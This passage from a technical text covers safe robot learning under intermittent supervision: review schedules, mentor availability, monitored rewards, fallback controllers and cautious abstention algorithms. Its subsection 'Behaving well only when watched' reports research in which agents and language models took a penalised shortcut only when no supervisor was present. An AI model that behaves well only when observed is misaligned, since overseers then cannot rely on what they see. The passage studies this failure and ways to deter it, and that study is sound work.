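The review times that are best for learning leave the longest gap at the end. In the schedule with four batches, the robot makes its last 602,000 decisions without a review, which takes nearly 17 hours at ten decisions a second. If errors are recoverable, this gap does little harm, because the robot has already learned from the earlier reviews. But a review can't undo an irreversible act, so the designer also has to limit the risk that builds up between reviews.

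Freezing the policy between reviews ensures the robot runs the policy the operator examined. If that policy is wrong, the robot will repeat the same error until the next review, but the familiarity test limits the harm from each repetition. Suppose the robot crosses a tram line only if the gap is within 0.25 seconds of a gap at which its operator crossed. With $L=0.02$ per second, a wrong crossing is at most 0.5 percentage points more dangerous than what the operator would have done.

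Suppose the robot crosses three times an hour, eight hours a day, and its policy is wrong by the full 0.5 points every time. The operator's own choice would carry no risk.

| Time between reviews | Crossings per robot | Chance that a tram hits one robot | Chance that a tram hits any of 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3 | 1.5% | 26% |
| One day | 24 | 11% | 91% |
| One week | 168 | 57% | over 99.9% |

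The last column assumes that all 20 robots run the same policy. To keep a single robot's daily risk below 1%, the designer could shrink the permitted distance to about 0.02 seconds, but far more gaps would then count as unfamiliar. Without the familiarity test, even hourly reviews offer no protection, because a single crossing in an unfamiliar state may be fatal.

A robot that meets an unfamiliar state between reviews has to wait for the next review, so the review interval becomes the delay for urgent questions. That is far longer than the delay of about 100 seconds that, by the earlier analysis of waiting, is tolerable in a million-step run with one-dimensional states. With one review a day, the robot could spend most of that 28-hour run waiting for its first answer. Unless someone is on call for urgent questions, the robot should keep to routes where every state is already familiar, and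 the operator can use the reviews to add new routes.

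## A mentor who is present only some of the time

Even an operator on call for urgent questions takes breaks, goes home and loses the connection. How long the robot must wait depends on both how common these absences are and what pattern they follow.

| Pattern of availability | Example | How long the robot may wait | Whether planning ahead helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance $p$ at each step | A noisy radio link | About $1/p$ steps on average, sometimes several times that | A little, if the robot can ask before it arrives |
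| Known timetable | An operator who works from nine to five | Until the next shift | A great deal |
| On and off periods of random length | A network with outages | Until the outage ends, which can take far longer than an average outage | Yes, for trips that are short compared with the time between outages |
| Absence linked to danger or to the robot's own actions | A tunnel without signal | Possibly forever | Only if the robot can foresee the absence |

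The calculations for these four patterns are unpublished derivations. They assume that the operator answers at once when the robot gets through.

### An independent chance at every step

Suppose the robot repeats an urgent question at every step and gets through each time with probability $p$. It is still waiting after $k$ steps with probability $(1-p)^k$, and these probabilities add up to the average wait:

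$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p)^k=\frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is 2%, the average wait is 50 steps, or five seconds. About 36% of waits are longer than that, 5% are longer than 150 steps, and 1% longer than 230. A million-step run with one-dimensional states needs about 1,000 urgent answers, and the longest wait for one will be around 370 steps.

The waits total about 50,000 steps, the same as with a constant delay of 50. The earlier limit on the delay also applies here, with $1/p$ in place of $D$, so $p$ has to be well above 0.1% for this run.

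The average wait is a good enough guide if the robot can stay where it is indefinitely. But some refuges are temporary, such as a traffic island that floods at high tide, and then the rare long waits matter most. Every refuge has to last about 570 steps, more than eleven times the average wait, to keep the chance that any of the 1,000 waits for an answer outlasts its refuge below 1%.

In this model, how long the robot has already waited doesn't change how much longer it should expect to wait. After 100 steps without an answer, the remaining wait is still 50 steps on average. The robot can't shorten the expected wait by choosing when to ask, but it can ask early. If it sees the two ramps from 230 steps away and asks about them then, it has a 99% chance of getting an answer before it reaches them.

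### Timetables and outages

An operator who works from nine to five is away for 16 hours, or 576,000 steps. A robot that asks a question at one minute past five could wait for more than half of a million-step run. Unlike the delay on a noisy link, this wait is predictable, so the robot can save unfamiliar streets for office hours and keep to familiar ones at night. If its refuge is safe for only an hour, it should stay out of unfamiliar places from five in the afternoon until eight in the morning. It may still come across something unexpected, such as a new building site.

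The robot should also store the random questions it can't send at night and send them in the morning. If it drops them, its sample contains only daytime steps, and the predictor can repeat the same error every night without correction. Dropping questions does less harm on a noisy link, because the ones that get through are still a fair sample.

Outages of random length are harder to plan for. Suppose the network stays up for 18,000 steps on average and then goes down for an average of 2,000, so the robot can reach its operator 90% of the time. If the network had an independent 90% chance of being up at each step, the robot would lose about 0.1 steps per question. If each outage is instead equally likely to end at any step, the robot loses 200 steps on average when it asks at a random moment, because one in ten questions falls in an outage and then waits about 2,000 steps.

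Outages of uneven length make this worse. If nine in ten last 100 steps and the tenth lasts 19,100, the average is still 2,000. But a robot that needs help at a random moment during an outage is nearly always in a long one, and has on average about 9,100 steps left to wait. In this case, though, after 100 steps without a connection the robot knows that the outage is a long one and can start looking for a better place to stop.

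The robot can also check the connection before it sets out. If outages are equally likely to begin at any step, the network has a 99.4% chance of staying up throughout a 100-step crossing. The chance falls to 76% for a 5,000-step trip.

### When absence coincides with danger

In a hypothetical run, the robot encounters 1,000 unfamiliar states. Ten are junctions where it can't stop and one of the two turns is fatal. The operator is out of reach in ten of the 1,000 states, so availability is 99%.

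If the absences fall at random, the operator has a 1% chance of being absent at each junction. Without the operator, the robot guesses right half the time, so it gets through all ten junctions with a probability of about 95%. If the ten absences fall on exactly the ten junctions, the operator is still available 99% of the time, but the robot's chance of survival is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%.

Robots often need help when they are likely to lose contact with their mentor. In the San Francisco power cut, for example, vehicles met dark traffic lights just when they were most likely to lose contact. Designers should therefore measure the mentor's availability when the robot urgently needs an answer, since an average over the whole day can hide the problem.

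Waiting may not help either. A robot that stops in a tunnel without signal to wait for an answer will never get one. It has to ask its questions before it enters, or go back to where it last had a connection if it can do so safely.

### Robots that ask whoever is nearby

A robot can also learn where help is likely and plan its route accordingly. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) studies an office robot that sometimes loses track of where it is. The paper uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see its state directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state.

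Each place $s$ may have a person with three numbers attached: an availability $\alpha_s$, an accuracy $\eta_s$ and a cost of being interrupted. If the robot asks there, then

$$P(\text{correct answer})=\alpha_s\,\eta_s,\qquad P(\text{no answer})=1-\alpha_s$$

Asking incurs a penalty only if the person answers. These people tell the robot where it is but don't choose its actions, so they are not quite mentors. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action that doesn't involve asking. The model doesn't let it keep asking in the hope of a different result, as it might with a noisy sensor.

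In this model, silence is evidence about where the robot is. Suppose the robot is 75% sure that it is outside the office of someone who answers 70% of the time, and the only other possibility is that it is outside the office of someone who answers 40% of the time. If it asks and hears nothing, it should be only 60% sure that it is outside the first office.

The robot doesn't know the availabilities, so it estimates them while it works. Rosenthal and Veloso's team tested this on a small problem with two people, where a right turn adds 10 to the reward, a wrong turn subtracts 10 and an answer subtracts 1. After 5,000 runs, the robot's estimates were 67% and 41%, and the true values were 70% and 40%. It recalculated its plan only when an estimate had changed significantly, which happened 20 to 30 times. Earlier methods needed at least 1,000 recalculations on problems of similar size.

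Learning about people lowered the robot's reward, however. Over 10,000 runs, the robot earned an average of 3.0 per run, while one that always followed its current best plan earned 4.7 and one that knew the true values from the start earned 5.6. Rosenthal and colleagues still preferred the learner that explores, because the one that followed its current best plan did very badly when it started on the path with less help. The estimates can also stay biased. When a robot gets no answer and doesn't know where it is, it can't tell who failed to respond, so it lowers its estimate for everyone it might have asked, including someone who always answers.

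A more realistic test used availability data collected from 78 offices to plan a trip through part of the building. The robot took a longer route that passed more people who were likely to be in their offices.

### How long to wait before looking elsewhere

The same group built CoBots, robots that have no arms and need someone to press the lift buttons for them. In Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012), *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, one CoBot travelled more than 8.7 km in two weeks. If a passenger told it the wrong floor, it detected the error after leaving the lift and asked for help to get back in. A wrong or missing answer only delayed this robot.

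Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied how long a CoBot should wait at a lift if nobody comes. They first modelled arrivals as a Poisson process, the continuous version of an independent chance at each step. Under that model the robot never left, because the chance that someone would turn up kept growing with time.

They switched to a rule from the ski rental problem, in which a skier has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. The robot waits as long as it would take to fetch someone from an office, and then goes to fetch them. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot has help within six. At worst, getting help takes twice as long as it would have with perfect foresight.

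This rule needs no model of the mentor's availability, so its limit on time holds even when the mentor's absence is linked to danger. But it requires that someone else can help, that the robot knows how long it takes to fetch them, and that neither waiting nor travelling is dangerous.

In simulations of two floors, where someone used the lift every five or ten minutes, the robot found help faster by following the rule than by waiting indefinitely. Going straight to the offices was faster still, usually taking less than three minutes. But waiting first halved the number of offices the robot disturbed on the busier floor and cut it by a fifth on the other.

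Disturbing fewer people matters because a robot that asks for help too often can make its mentors unavailable. In a survey of 50 people, Rosenthal and Veloso found that willingness to help depended significantly on how recently and how often the robot had asked. If respondents came from an office and found another person already at the lift, only 47% were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody was there.

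A trial with a real robot showed that early estimates of availability can be too high. Normal lift traffic suggested that the robot would wait five to ten minutes for help, but at first it waited only a minute on average because curious people were following it around. Once the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before giving up and going to look for someone.

If errors are recoverable, a learner with several part-time advisers may lose little from their absences. In the "sleeping" version of the bandit problem, only some actions or advisers are available at each step. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) proves regret of order $\sqrt{TK\ln M}$ for $K$ actions and $M$ advisers, the same order as when every adviser is always available. For actions that are unavailable at random, *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial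 Rewards* (2020) proves regret of order $K^2\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier methods reached $(KT)^{2/3}$. Both bounds compare the learner only with what was available at each step, so they leave out the loss that matters at a tram line, which comes from the absence itself.

### Rewards that only a monitor reveals

An agent may also be unable to see its reward when its supervisor is absent. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody tells it off, but the floor is still wet. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with an environment that produces a reward at every step and a monitor, such as the owner or a sensor, that determines whether the agent observes it. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward, including rewards it never sees.

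The monitor has its own states, which can depend on what the agent does. For example, the agent may be able to switch the monitor on by pressing a button, or may have to go to a room with a sensor. The framework can therefore describe an absence that the agent causes, although the feedback comes only after the action.

Parisi and colleagues tested several learners on a nine-cell grid. The reward was 1 at the goal and −10 in penalty cells, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. A learner that treated unseen rewards as zero crossed the penalty cells with the monitor off, then requested monitoring just as it reached the goal. One that ignored unmonitored steps requested monitoring all the time and acted at random when monitoring was unavailable. The learner that solved every version kept a table of the rewards it had seen and used them whenever the monitor was off.

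They proved that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions:

1. The agent can get from any combined state of environment and monitor to any other.
2. The agent can observe every reward in at least some circumstances.
3. The monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

The first condition excludes irreversible errors, so the theorem can't protect a robot from a canal.

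Ordinary exploration methods work poorly here even when every action can be undone. Many are optimistic, meaning they try whatever might be best. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can see what two coins are worth only after it presses a button. Pressing the button earns nothing, so an optimistic agent goes straight to the nearer, smaller coin and never finds out that the other is worth more.

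### When the problem has no solution

If the agent can never see some reward, it may have no way to learn the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) distinguishes three cases according to the reward functions that fit everything the agent could observe. The problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for all of these reward functions, and unsolvable if no policy is. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as when the monitor never shows anything.

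*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with unsolvable problems by assuming the worst. In its example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a treasure or a snake, but the agent can never see which. The cautious agent takes the gold, so it never gets the treasure if the third path leads there. Because the agent assumes that rewards it can never see are as low as possible, the value it calculates is a lower bound on the true value.

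Pessimism alone would stop the agent from looking at rewards that it could have seen. The algorithm therefore sets some episodes aside for trying to observe unseen rewards, and acts on its worst-case estimates in the rest. With high probability, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case policy on all but about

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last term, $\rho$, is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, and it plays the same part as $p$ did for waiting. A monitor that works 5% of the time makes the bound 20 times as large as one that always works, and Kazemipour and colleagues showed that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

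In tests with a 5% monitor, the agent still found the cautious policy. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked, because it could plan around the monitor.

The guarantee doesn't cover the excepted steps, and there can be many of them. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is $10^{10}$, and that many steps would take 32 years at ten decisions a second. In the tests, the agent visited cells with a hidden penalty of 10 before it learned to avoid them, and a robot that learned about trams this way might be destroyed in the process.

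### Guessing what the monitor would have shown

An agent that can generalize may do well even on a problem that is formally unsolvable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it could see rewards only in the left half. A neural network learned to predict the rewards in that half, and the robot then watered the plants in the right half equally well.

Then they put cacti in the right half and penalized the robot for watering them, but the robot never saw the penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Local generalization also infers from familiar cases to new ones, but the safety proof limits how far from a familiar case the agent may apply its answer, and this network had no such limit.

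Mohammedalamen and Bowling made the robot more careful by training 500 reward predictors and choosing a policy that does well under the most pessimistic of them. The robot then watered some kinds of unknown plant a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants slightly more often. That reduction is useful when the mistake is an overwatered plant, but it falls well short of a guarantee against catastrophe.

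### Behaving well only when watched

Intermittent supervision can also give an agent a reason to behave differently when nobody is watching. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one called the absent supervisor. The agent can take a long path to its goal or a shortcut. It loses points for the shortcut only if a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. The designers wanted it to take the long path every time. They compared the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test, and noted that nobody had yet studied it for reinforcement learning agents.

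*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) later found the same failure in language models. Models trained on this test quickly settled on the shortcut and never found the safe path. Their visible reward rose, while the hidden reward, which also counts the unpunished violations, stayed near zero. A model with 14 billion parameters showed a smaller gap between the two rewards but learned the same shortcut.

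Parisi and colleagues' table of past rewards wouldn't automatically fix this. In the gridworld, an agent without a supervisor receives a score that omits the penalty, rather than a blank. This breaks the condition that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections as a remedy. Few might be enough, judging by the rewards in a later version of the test, from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The safe path earns 41 points there, and the shortcut earns 47, minus 30 if the supervisor is present. A supervisor whom the agent can see half the time doesn't deter it during the other half. But if the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was there, and the supervisor were present with probability $q$, the shortcut would earn $47-30q$ on average, which is less than 41 when $q$ exceeds 20%.

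## What the agent does while it waits

An agent whose mentor is late, over budget or out of reach still has to act at every step. The earlier calculations assumed the agent had a waiting action that was safe and kept its situation unchanged, but many real machines have no such action.

A fallback policy must be safe to start from the agent's current state, stay safe for the longest possible wait, and leave the agent able to use the mentor's answer when it comes. Stopping meets all three conditions for a robot in a warehouse aisle, but not for a car in a motorway lane or for an aircraft.

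| Fallback | Safe to start? | Safe for the longest wait? | Can the agent still use the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot stops in an aisle | Yes | Yes, for hours | Yes |
| Car stops in a motorway lane | No, the traffic behind may hit it | No | Only if nothing hits it |
| Car stops in a lay-by | Yes, if it can reach one | Usually | Yes, once it can rejoin the traffic |
| Aircraft stops in mid-air | Impossible | Impossible | No |
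| Aircraft flies in circles | Yes, in clear airspace | Until fuel runs low | Yes, if it has the fuel to carry it out |

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, also distinguish systems that can stop safely from those that must keep moving. Ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft has to stay in a safe orbit.

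Designers can easily forget that the agent must be able to resume. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) test language models that control a humanoid robot. They count it as an error if the robot doesn't stop when its camera disconnects, and also if it still refuses to move after the camera reconnects.

### Missed deadlines

A machine without a planned fallback often repeats its last command when an answer is late. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested this in a driving simulator where a model had to deliver each new plan by a deadline. The late answers came from the car's own driving model rather than a human, but the car still had to act without them.

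With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, a model called SimLingo covered about half of the route length and collided on 80 to 90% of routes. Another model, ORION, needs about 1,020 milliseconds per plan, so it missed every deadline and never left the start. Repeating the last command kept ORION's stationary car safe but was unsafe for SimLingo's moving car.

Old information did much less harm when the car could combine it with new information. The researchers froze SimLingo's camera image for up to three seconds at a time but let the model keep planning with the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed near their usual rate.

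The researchers also ran tests with a real car, at up to 4 metres per second along a 143-metre route. The car followed each planned path using its current position, which is a better fallback than repeating a steering command. One model completed every trip when the researchers delayed its plans by an extra half second or one second. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

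### Switching to a controller that engineers trust

The Simplex architecture handles such moments by giving a machine two controllers. One, which may be a neural network, performs well but has no safety guarantee, and the other is simple enough for engineers to verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller needn't be able to do the whole job.

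The switch has to happen early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. If a car can brake at a rate $a$, then at a speed $v$ and a distance $d$ from the wall it is safe only if

$$v^2\le 2ad$$

With brakes that take off 8 metres per second every second, a car at that speed needs about 125 metres.

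States that satisfy this condition form a safe set. If the car is in the set and brakes fully, it stays in the set. A basic version of Simplex uses such a set at every step:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that this action leads to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the machine takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the trusted controller acts.

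Either way the next state is in the safe set, so the machine never leaves it. The proof doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works.

Fighter jets have a system of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The advice was correct and prompt, but the student was unconscious and couldn't follow it. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then leveled the wings and pulled the plane up.

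This system waits until almost the last moment, because pilots would switch it off if it interrupted them needlessly. Its designers consider an intervention justified if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point when intervening would be too late. A robot with a slow mentor has a similar reason to delay its fallback, since the mentor may still answer. But the longer the robot delays, the more it relies on accurate predictions.

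The agent also needs a way to switch back from the trusted controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the trusted controller in the traditional design keeps control forever once it takes over, which would make a late answer useless. The paper's version returns control to the neural network and retrains it to propose fewer unsafe actions.

### Keeping a safe plan in hand

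For a complicated machine, computing the whole safe set in advance can take too long, because the work may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state that the machine is about to enter. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking, and a set of safe resting states. Each step goes like this:

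1. The robot simulates the action that its learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting state without passing through an unsafe one, the real robot takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

A running robot, for instance, may take another stride only if a simulation shows that it could still slow down and stand upright afterwards. If this check takes too long, the robot can safely treat the result as a "no". A robot that follows this rule always has a safe way to stop, provided it starts at rest in a safe state and the simulation is exact.

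A predictive safety filter doesn't need a fixed backup policy. At each step it looks for a complete safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learned policy proposed. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad g(x_i,u_i)\le 0,\quad x_N\in\mathcal{S}_f$$

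Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action, $f$ predicts the next state, $g$ encodes the safety rules, and $\mathcal{S}_f$ is a set of states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. The machine takes only the first action and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed this fallback in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

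Saving the last good plan also spares engineers from verifying the program that produces the plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) instead checks each plan as it is made. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

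If the machine has to learn how it moves, its predictions are uncertain, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts states from which the backup policy works with high probability. Over a long run, that probability has to be extremely high. If each check had up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, adding the risks over a million steps would give a bound of 100 on the probability of an error, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

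All these methods require the designer to specify what is unsafe. A filter can keep the delivery robot out of a canal that appears on its map, but the robot still needs its mentor to learn which of two unmarked ramps leads to the canal.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the goal of a fallback is what the standard SAE J3016 calls the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. A self-driving vehicle with no human on standby has to reach this condition on its own.

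The risk is "minimal" compared with the alternatives, but it may still be high. A car with a failed sensor may have no better option than to stop in a motorway lane, but that is a bad way to wait for advice.

A stop can also be safe for the vehicle but harmful to others, as the congestion in the San Francisco power cut showed.

### Asking while the fallback still works

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a backup policy that halts can avoid a collision only if the obstacle is far enough away. An agent must also ask its questions early enough, because a robot that asks about the two ramps after it has started down one of them no longer has a fallback.

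One solution is for the agent to treat every unfamiliar state as off limits until the mentor answers. Wabersich and Zeilinger do something similar in the simplest version of their filter, where every plan must stay in the region where the robot's model predicts well. Their method has no mentor, so its combination with one is unpublished. This solution also requires the agent to recognize an unfamiliar state before entering it.

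How early the robot must ask depends on its speed $v$, its braking rate $a$ and the delay $\tau$ in seconds. To get its answer without having to brake, it must ask at a distance of at least

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, can stop in 0.75 metres and waits five seconds for an answer. If it asks at least 8.25 metres before the ramps, it can keep moving. If it asks between 8.25 and 0.75 metres before them, it may have to stop and wait. In the last 0.75 metres it can't stop in time, so it faces the Heaven or Hell problem.

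If the robot's sensors can't recognize the ramps until it is five metres away, it can slow down to 0.94 metres per second, or keep its speed and sometimes have to stop. Either way, a slow mentor delays the robot but doesn't endanger it, as long as the robot can see further than its stopping distance.

A car on a motorway needs far more notice. If it is travelling at 30 metres per second and can slow by 6 metres per second each second, the formula gives 225 metres. That isn't enough if the car would have to stop in its lane, so it needs the answer before it passes the last exit or lay-by, even if the unfamiliar stretch of road is several kilometres further on. An aircraft has to ask while it still has enough fuel to circle for the longest possible wait and then land.

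### Learning from a safe baseline

Some fallbacks keep the agent safe and also let it keep working. If the delivery robot knows a route that works reasonably well, it can keep delivering along that route while the operator is away. If errors are recoverable, it can also give up some of the reward from that route to try others.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that a learner's total expected reward never fall below a fixed share of what the default option would have earned. They track how much room the learner has with a budget:

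$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

Here $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen at step $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the default, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the default's reward that the learner may give up. The budget $Z_t$ must never be negative, and each use of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it.

Suppose the known route earns 0.8 per trip on average, and the robot may give up 10% of that. Each trip on the known route adds 0.08 to the budget, and a trip on a new route that earns nothing subtracts 0.72. After nine trips on the known route, the budget is 0.72, which is enough to cover one such failure. The robot doesn't know the new route's average, so it calculates a cautious estimate of the budget and tries the route only if that estimate would stay at zero or above.

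The simplest strategy is to save up first and explore later, but this multiplies the bound on regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, here 12.5. Wu and colleagues' algorithm alternates between saving and exploring, which only adds a term to the regret, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid such a term. By the same formula, if waiting earns nothing, waiting for the length of one trip takes 0.72 from the budget, as much as a failed experiment.

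*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later states, the baseline may not add to the budget immediately. For example, a robot halfway down a new route has to drive back before it can use the known route.

Similar methods work when safety is a separate constraint. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that starts with a policy it knows to be strictly safe, meaning the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. With high probability, the agent never violates the constraint, and its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the total violation stays bounded but may not be zero.

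Liaw and Plaut explain that this kind of learning can't prevent catastrophes because it generally requires a limit on the harm from any one step and a known amount of slack. Suppose the rules allow one scraped kerb per 100 trips on average, and the known route causes none. The robot can then try a new route on 1% of its trips, even if it scrapes the kerb every time. If the new route leads into a canal instead, the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips on the same schedule.

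### Abstaining when there is no mentor

At each step, the agent in Liaw and Plaut's model sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation. It can abstain for a reward of zero, or commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

The zero input represents the situation the agent knows best, where committing earns a positive reward. Inputs farther from zero are less familiar. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Regret compares the agent with one that always makes the better of the two choices.

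The paper's first theorem shows why the agent must consider how unfamiliar an input is before it experiments. Suppose committing earns $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, and distant inputs are common enough that the average distance $\lVert x\rVert$ is infinite. An agent that always commits at the first step then has an infinite expected loss, because that loss is at least $L$ times the average distance, minus 1. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first doesn't help, and neither does committing only with some fixed probability. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so the theorem applies to them.

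The other impossibility theorem, which came up earlier, shows that caution isn't always enough. Its proof places every input at distance $T$, the length of the run, and compares two worlds:

1. In the good world, committing always earns 1. In the bad one, it always earns $1-LT$.
2. An agent that has only abstained has seen nothing that would tell it which world it is in.
3. If it never commits, it gives up a total reward of $T$ in the good world.
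4. If it commits even once, it loses $LT-1$ in the bad world.

Whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of the worlds. Sublinear regret is possible only if the agent sees enough inputs close to what it knows.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only in a trusted region, a ball around zero with radius $\ln T$. It divides this region into small cubes with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Each step goes like this:

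1. If the input lies outside all the cubes, the agent abstains.
2. Otherwise it takes the average reward from its past commitments in that cube. It adds a margin for noise and another, $L\sqrt n\,w$, for differences within the cube.
3. If the total is negative, committing is almost certainly harmful there, and the agent abstains.
4. If not, the agent commits and records the reward.

The agent risks mistakes inside the trusted region. With $L=1$ and a million steps, one mistake there can lose about 14, which the agent can make up over a run that long. A mistake outside the region could lose far more.

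When the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut bound the expected regret, up to a constant factor, by the sum of two terms. The first covers learning inside the trusted region. If $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, this term is $L+\sigma^2$ times

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\;T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$$

The second term covers rewards the agent gives up outside the region. It is $T$ times the chance that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from zero. Both terms are sublinear in $T$ for any fixed distribution.

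The bound is weak for runs of realistic length. With $n=1$, $L+\sigma^2=1$ and every constant set to one, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million steps, but an agent that always abstains has regret of at most one million. The bound improves on always abstaining only after about 25 million steps, which is a month at ten decisions a second. With $n=3$ and a million steps, the trusted region contains about 44 million cubes, far more than the agent could try.

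The algorithm did much better in simulations than these figures suggest. Liaw and Plaut tested it on one-dimensional inputs in runs of up to 500,000 steps and compared it with a standard algorithm, Lipschitz UCB1.

| Reward for committing | Very unfamiliar inputs are rare (Gaussian) | Very unfamiliar inputs are common (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Both algorithms do well | Both algorithms do well |
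| $1-\lvert x\rvert$, so harmful beyond a distance of 1 | Both algorithms do well | The cautious algorithm does well, and Lipschitz UCB1 does extremely badly |

Caution was decisive only in the last case, where the agent often met inputs on which committing was ruinous. In a million-step run with Cauchy inputs, about 4.6% of the inputs fall outside the trusted region, so the agent abstains on roughly 46,000 steps whether or not committing would have been safe. The tests were small and illustrative, and Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive algorithm they could fairly compare with theirs.

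### When abstaining is not safe

In this model, abstaining always earns zero and the agent's choices don't affect what it sees next, so it can always wait safely by abstaining. A warehouse robot can wait almost as safely by stopping, but a robot on a tram line can't, because a tram could hit it.

If abstaining could also lose any amount, and the agent didn't know where, both choices might be ruinous, as in the example of the two ramps. Designers could try to limit the loss from abstaining by combining the algorithm with a safety filter, so that the robot enters only states from which it can stop safely. But the robot's route would then affect its later inputs, and the regret bound covers only inputs that don't depend on the agent's choices.

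The model also has no permanent traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the agent can tolerate any single loss in it if the run is long enough, which isn't true when a robot is destroyed. The trusted region therefore protects a real robot only if nothing inside the region can destroy it.

Liaw and Plaut designed the algorithm for an agent without a mentor, but they note that an agent may also need to behave safely on its own until help arrives. A robot could use the algorithm overnight, save the inputs on which it abstained, and ask the mentor about them in the morning. Each answer would tell it what to do in a situation it had been right not to test. Liaw and Plaut don't analyse this case, and the robot would need a safe place to wait overnight.

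## Acting on old observations

Camera images take time to process and transmit, so a robot may have to decide whether to brake or wait from an outdated view of its surroundings, which is less safe than using a current one. In *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) distinguish three delays that can affect an agent.

| What is late | Example | What the robot lacks |
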